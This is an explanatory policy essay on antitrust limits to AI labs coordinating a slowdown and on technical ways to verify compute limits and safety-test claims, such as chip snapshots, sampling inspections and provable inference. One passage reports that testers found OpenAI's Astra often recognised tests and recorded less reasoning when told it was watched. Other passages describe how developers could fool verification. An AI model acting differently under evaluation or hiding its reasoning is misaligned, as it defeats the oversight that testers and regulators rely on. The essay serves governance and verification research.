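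Sharing a safety test is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law. If OpenAI gives Google a test for whether a model hides its intentions, Google can still decide what to release, when, and at what price. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests their statement as a model for AI, but warns that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

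Peer inspection falls between these. Test results for an unreleased model can reveal how good it is and when it will go on sale, which competitors should not tell each other. A permanent staff like INPO's could remove such details before passing on a finding, but inspectors on loan from a rival would already have seen them.

Agreeing to delay products is much riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the legality of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop. The risk is higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, since one company's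 failed test still holds back another's product. It is highest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other, because a court could treat that as an illegal limit on output without considering safety.

Nobody will trust a pause without clear commitments, a way to check them and a penalty for cheating, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies involved had made an illegal agreement.

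An invented example helps explain why courts are so suspicious. Suppose three developers each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months, because any that waited would lose customers to the other two. If all three agree to release one a year instead, each saves $2 billion a year and keeps its customers, whether or not it uses the extra time to make anything safer.

Safety may not be an adequate defence either. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the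 loss.

### The request for an exemption

The second step in Amodei's September essay was for frontier developers to coordinate with one another, and he asked for an antitrust waiver to allow this. Accounts differ on the waiver's scope. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a narrow waiver for coordinating safety standards. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that it would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

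Officials have mostly responded that no exemption is necessary. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, also thinks the companies can manage without an exemption, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

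They are probably right about sharing tests and threat information, which the Forum already does. Their answer is less convincing for joint limits on the pace of development, because a friendly meeting with the Justice Department would not stop a state attorney general or a group of customers from suing. Existing statutes give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The government also withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance since then.

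Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objects to companies asking for regulation and an exemption together, which he said "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, fears that the leading laboratories would write rules for everyone else and use them to stay ahead. His company came last in the comparison of safety policies, so strict common standards would burden it more than most. He could still be right, because companies that agree on a safety threshold will be tempted to choose one that their own models already meet.

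The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the burden of regulation would crush new companies. That argument applies less to rules like those Anthropic outlined in June 2026, which would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Such rules would exempt a start-up but might cover a mid-sized company trying to catch up with the leaders.

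Congress could avoid much of the problem by ordering developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. In his second essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

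No antitrust exemption appears to have become law by early December. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put it to a panel of contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Other proposals deal with testing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and three senators were working on a bill that would let the commerce secretary order tests before release. Baker Botts mentions no antitrust exemption in its summary of Anthropic's draft bill.

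### Legal protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade that links this dispute to the one over open weights. Developers that wanted antitrust protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection would let them cooperate on safety and on defences against theft and distillation.

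The institute wants American companies to have an alternative to Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The institute blames this partly on irregular American releases, because a business can't plan around a model that may never have a successor.

The trade partly addresses the fear of a cartel. If three protected companies raised their prices together, customers could switch to open models that dozens of hosts sell at close to running cost. But customers who need the most advanced models would have less protection, because the institute doesn't propose that developers publish their best work immediately.

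The companies may be unwilling to release model weights in exchange for an exemption. If OpenAI believes it can already cooperate on safety without one, it has little reason to give away models to get it. Anthropic might value the protection more, but it would have to publish weights for the first time, and it has been one of the main critics of releasing capable models.

The institute accepts that the released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It thinks only a narrow range of models would meet all three conditions, and the hacking risk may mean that none would. An American model that beats GLM-5.3 at coding will probably also be better at finding software flaws, and publishing it would let any attacker download a more capable hacking tool. The evaluators could refuse to pass it,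 but then the developer would miss its scheduled release. If the developer lost its legal protection as a result, everyone involved would be under pressure to find the model safe.

The schedule could also undermine a slowdown. If the companies used their protection to pause frontier work but kept publishing older models, the open models would gradually catch up with the paused ones. The companies could prevent this by postponing the releases too, but customers would then have less protection from companies that had just agreed to limit what they sell.

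## Verifying a rival's claims without seeing its secrets

A promise to limit AI development is worth little to a rival who can't tell whether the developer has kept it. Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic can help, but they mostly read records that the company keeps, and American and Chinese companies are unlikely to admit each other's evaluators. Some researchers are therefore looking for evidence that a rival could check without seeing the model or its training data, and that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to cheat.

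Arms inspectors once solved a similar problem for missiles. A Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). An AI model gives off nothing comparable, and the same chips can train a model for medical research or for breaking into computers, so an inspector has to find out what the chips calculated.

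### Following one training run

Suppose several developers agree not to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train any model, and one of them later announces, "We did not train a model above the agreed size." Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a rival could check this. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.)

The check starts on the chips used for training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, and training changes that piece at every step. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, on average once every ten days, and save a copy of its piece. The moments have to be random because a developer who could predict them could swap in fake weights just before each one.

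The developer keeps the copy of the weights, and the chip stores only a hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An inspector who reads the hash learns nothing about the weights, but the developer can't later present different weights as the originals.

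The developer also has to keep a record of every training run, including the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record, ideally handing over those for the data and settings before training starts. At that point it can't know which weights the chips will save, so it would struggle to invent a false record that leads to them. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material during training. The gap is larger now than in 2023 because developers rely much more on the later stages of training.

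Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the developer owns. They visit the data centre, or the developer sends the chips to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must produce a training record that matches each hash. If it can't, the inspectors have probably found a training run it wanted to hide.

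Finally, the inspectors test whether the record is true by repeating parts of the training. They do this on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers approved by both sides and disconnected from the outside world. Suppose the saved weights divide a run into 200 equal segments. The inspectors choose ten, load the weights from the start of each, repeat the training with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved weights. This takes 5% of the original run's computation. Software on the cluster then adds up the operations and reports whether the total is within the limit, without showing the inspectors the data or weights.

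This last step is the least secure. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so inspectors must accept approximate ones. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the test with false records. Shavit acknowledges that no known method is both efficient and provably hard to fool. He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat can't prepare for all of them.

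A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. But developers often have good reason to continue training an existing model, so a workable rule would probably have to allow this and count the operations used to train the earlier model too.

### How many chips to check

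Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, because finding one chip that was used in a hidden run is enough to expose the run. If a share *f* of the chips took part, a random check misses the run with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Example | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
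|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 chips out of 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 out of 1 million | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 out of 10 million | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips used to cheat and hardly at all on the total number of chips, so a large company is no harder to inspect than a small one if both cheat with 1% of their chips. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger company's chips, so it is easier to hide there.

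Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to detect hidden training runs worldwide. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations. Over 30 days, such a run needs only about 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total. To have a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With ten times as many chips in the world, it would take about 2,300 people, but only about 230 if they just had to catch runs of at least 10²⁶ operations.

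These figures hold only if inspectors choose chips at random from a complete register and always recognise a chip that took part. Some recognition failures only mean that inspectors need more checks. With one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips in a month-long run would have none, which raises the 299 checks in the table to 314. If inspectors recognised only half the chips they should, they would need 598. But more checks won't help if the developer has a false record that passes every time, or knows in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

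The calculation also doesn't cover runs that only just exceed the limit. A snapshot from before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice the size of the inspectors' threshold. Inspectors could set their threshold at half the agreed limit, but they would then have to check about twice as many chips.

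### Chips that nobody declared

If the 1,300 chips in Shavit's example are missing from the register, inspectors could check every other chip in the world and find nothing. He thinks governments could build a nearly complete register because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Inspectors would count the chips there and track them to their owners. However, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the plan needs. Some chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish this work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

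*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting data centres that are too small for a large training run, but developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. If the rules exempted every site with fewer than 500 chips, three such sites working together could carry out the run in Shavit's example.

Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Critics called this Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing it to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which also require factories and pharmacies to register, and which have neither made the medicine expensive nor created a police state.

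The comparison is fair about the burden, since few private individuals buy data-centre chips. It is less reassuring about whether the register would work, because the rules for Xanax can still work if some pills go missing. Plan A would also eventually let either government halt the chips remotely, whereas pharmacists don't have to accept similar control by a foreign power. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China is already suspicious of such technology, and cites a 2025 dispute over American lawmakers' suggestion that Nvidia's chips should allow tracking and remote shutdown.

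Because any single method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of verification. It considers checks on chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure electricity use, and whistleblower programmes. A secret data centre can stay off a register, but it still needs electricity and staff, one of whom may report it.

### When size is the wrong measure

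Even a perfect count of operations doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of skill. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years, and a developer could then build it without breaking the agreement. Governments could lower the limit to match, but inspectors would have to make about eight times as many checks. Distillation weakens such a limit further, as it weakens the European Union's threshold.

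Shavit's system could enforce other rules. Since the developer has to load the finished weights onto the trusted cluster, software there could measure the model's hacking skill and report whether it exceeds an agreed score. It could also search the training data for examples of cyberattacks. Such rules are closer to what people fear, but inspectors would depend on the quality of the tests.

### "Our safety tests were run properly on the model we deploy"

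This claim is harder to check than the one about size. A rival would want to know that the developer tested the same model it sells, that it ran the tests as described, and that the tests could have revealed a serious danger. Technical methods can help verify the first two.

One method is hardware attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement that it is running a program and a set of weights with particular hashes. If the hashes from the test match those from the data centre that serves customers, the model is the same. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software that runs in a sealed-off area of an AI chip, confirms which model is running, and sends out only a yes or no. But the owner of a data centre has unlimited physical access to its chips, and Shavit points out that anyone with such access can eventually defeat these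 protections. The rival also has to trust the manufacturer, which would be hard for China when the manufacturer is American.

*Recomputation* lets a rival check what a developer is running without trusting the developer's chips. A device on the network cable records what goes into and out of the developer's machines. Inspectors later feed some of the same requests to the approved model on a computer they trust. If the answers differ by more than small rounding errors, the developer was probably running something else.

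A neutral test site can protect both sides' secrets. The developer brings its weights, the tester brings its questions, and only the score leaves the site, so the developer can't train its model on the questions and the tester can't copy the model. The site should also record every attempt. If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test by luck, a developer that secretly takes the test ten times has a 97% chance of passing at least once, and could then present a genuine certificate for that attempt.

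Mathematical proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic and partners in academia and industry released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model wrote a reply without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model. After the model answers a request, the developer can calculate a proof that anyone can check against the fingerprint. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

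Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much computing power as running the model normally. A company could reduce this by proving only a random sample of its replies. Proving one in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 9% to its computing. The formula for chips applies here too, so if the company had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 299 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

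For now, using FlashProve would require a company to change how it runs its models. FlashProve uses a version of Maverick that calculates with whole numbers, while normal services use decimals and round them. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number version's preferred choice at every token. Looser matching is possible but proves less. The team proved mathematically that its method is sound, but doesn't promise that the working code follows the proven version exactly. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in Claude, though it suggests that such proofs could become part of "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

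None of these methods can show that the tests were good. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats, and a neutral site with flawless hardware would have certified that score, even though OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning showed that the model could do much better.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They also found that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Hardware could have proved that the answers came from Astra, but not that Astra would give customers the same answers.

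### What leaks out

These methods are supposed to protect trade secrets, but even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. If a rival may ask whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, then 2 × 10²⁵, then 4 × 10²⁵, it soon knows roughly how large the run was. The parties can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, though they then can't follow up on an answer that looks suspicious.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that this conflict is likely to remain however good the technology becomes. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Better analysis of an AI developer's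 power use or network traffic would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them infer things the developer is entitled to keep secret.

The article also observes that a country might not want verification. If two countries expect to stay roughly level, each gains from early warning of the other's large training runs. But a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give that warning.

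### What exists and what the July letter asks for

The hardware pilots are still small. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes the recomputation system it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the protections and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting the field, but the outside team at Lucid is a good sign, because it is hard to trust a method that only its inventors have tried to break.

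On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to The AI Daily Brief, they believe that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) describes tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

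The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI supported the request in a company statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company expects that the world will need to pace AI development "at some point in the future". A company can endorse that without changing its present plans.

The request also appeals to people who doubt that a slowdown would be wise. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but they want the government to speed up work on verification so that countries that distrust each other have the option of an agreement. According to Free Times, the US government has maintained that verification tools aren't mature enough for a treaty. That is true, and it is a reason to fund their development.

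In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. If he is right, the main benefit of better verification tools is that data centres could keep serving customers during a pause, which would make it far cheaper and governments more likely to consider it.

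Governments may still decide against an agreement. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya doubts that being able to verify one would change their minds by itself, since they currently seem to think the rewards of faster AI outweigh the risks. He still wants the research done in advance, in case leaders become alarmed when little time remains. Starting early matters most for hardware, because chips bought without the necessary security features may be impossible to upgrade later.
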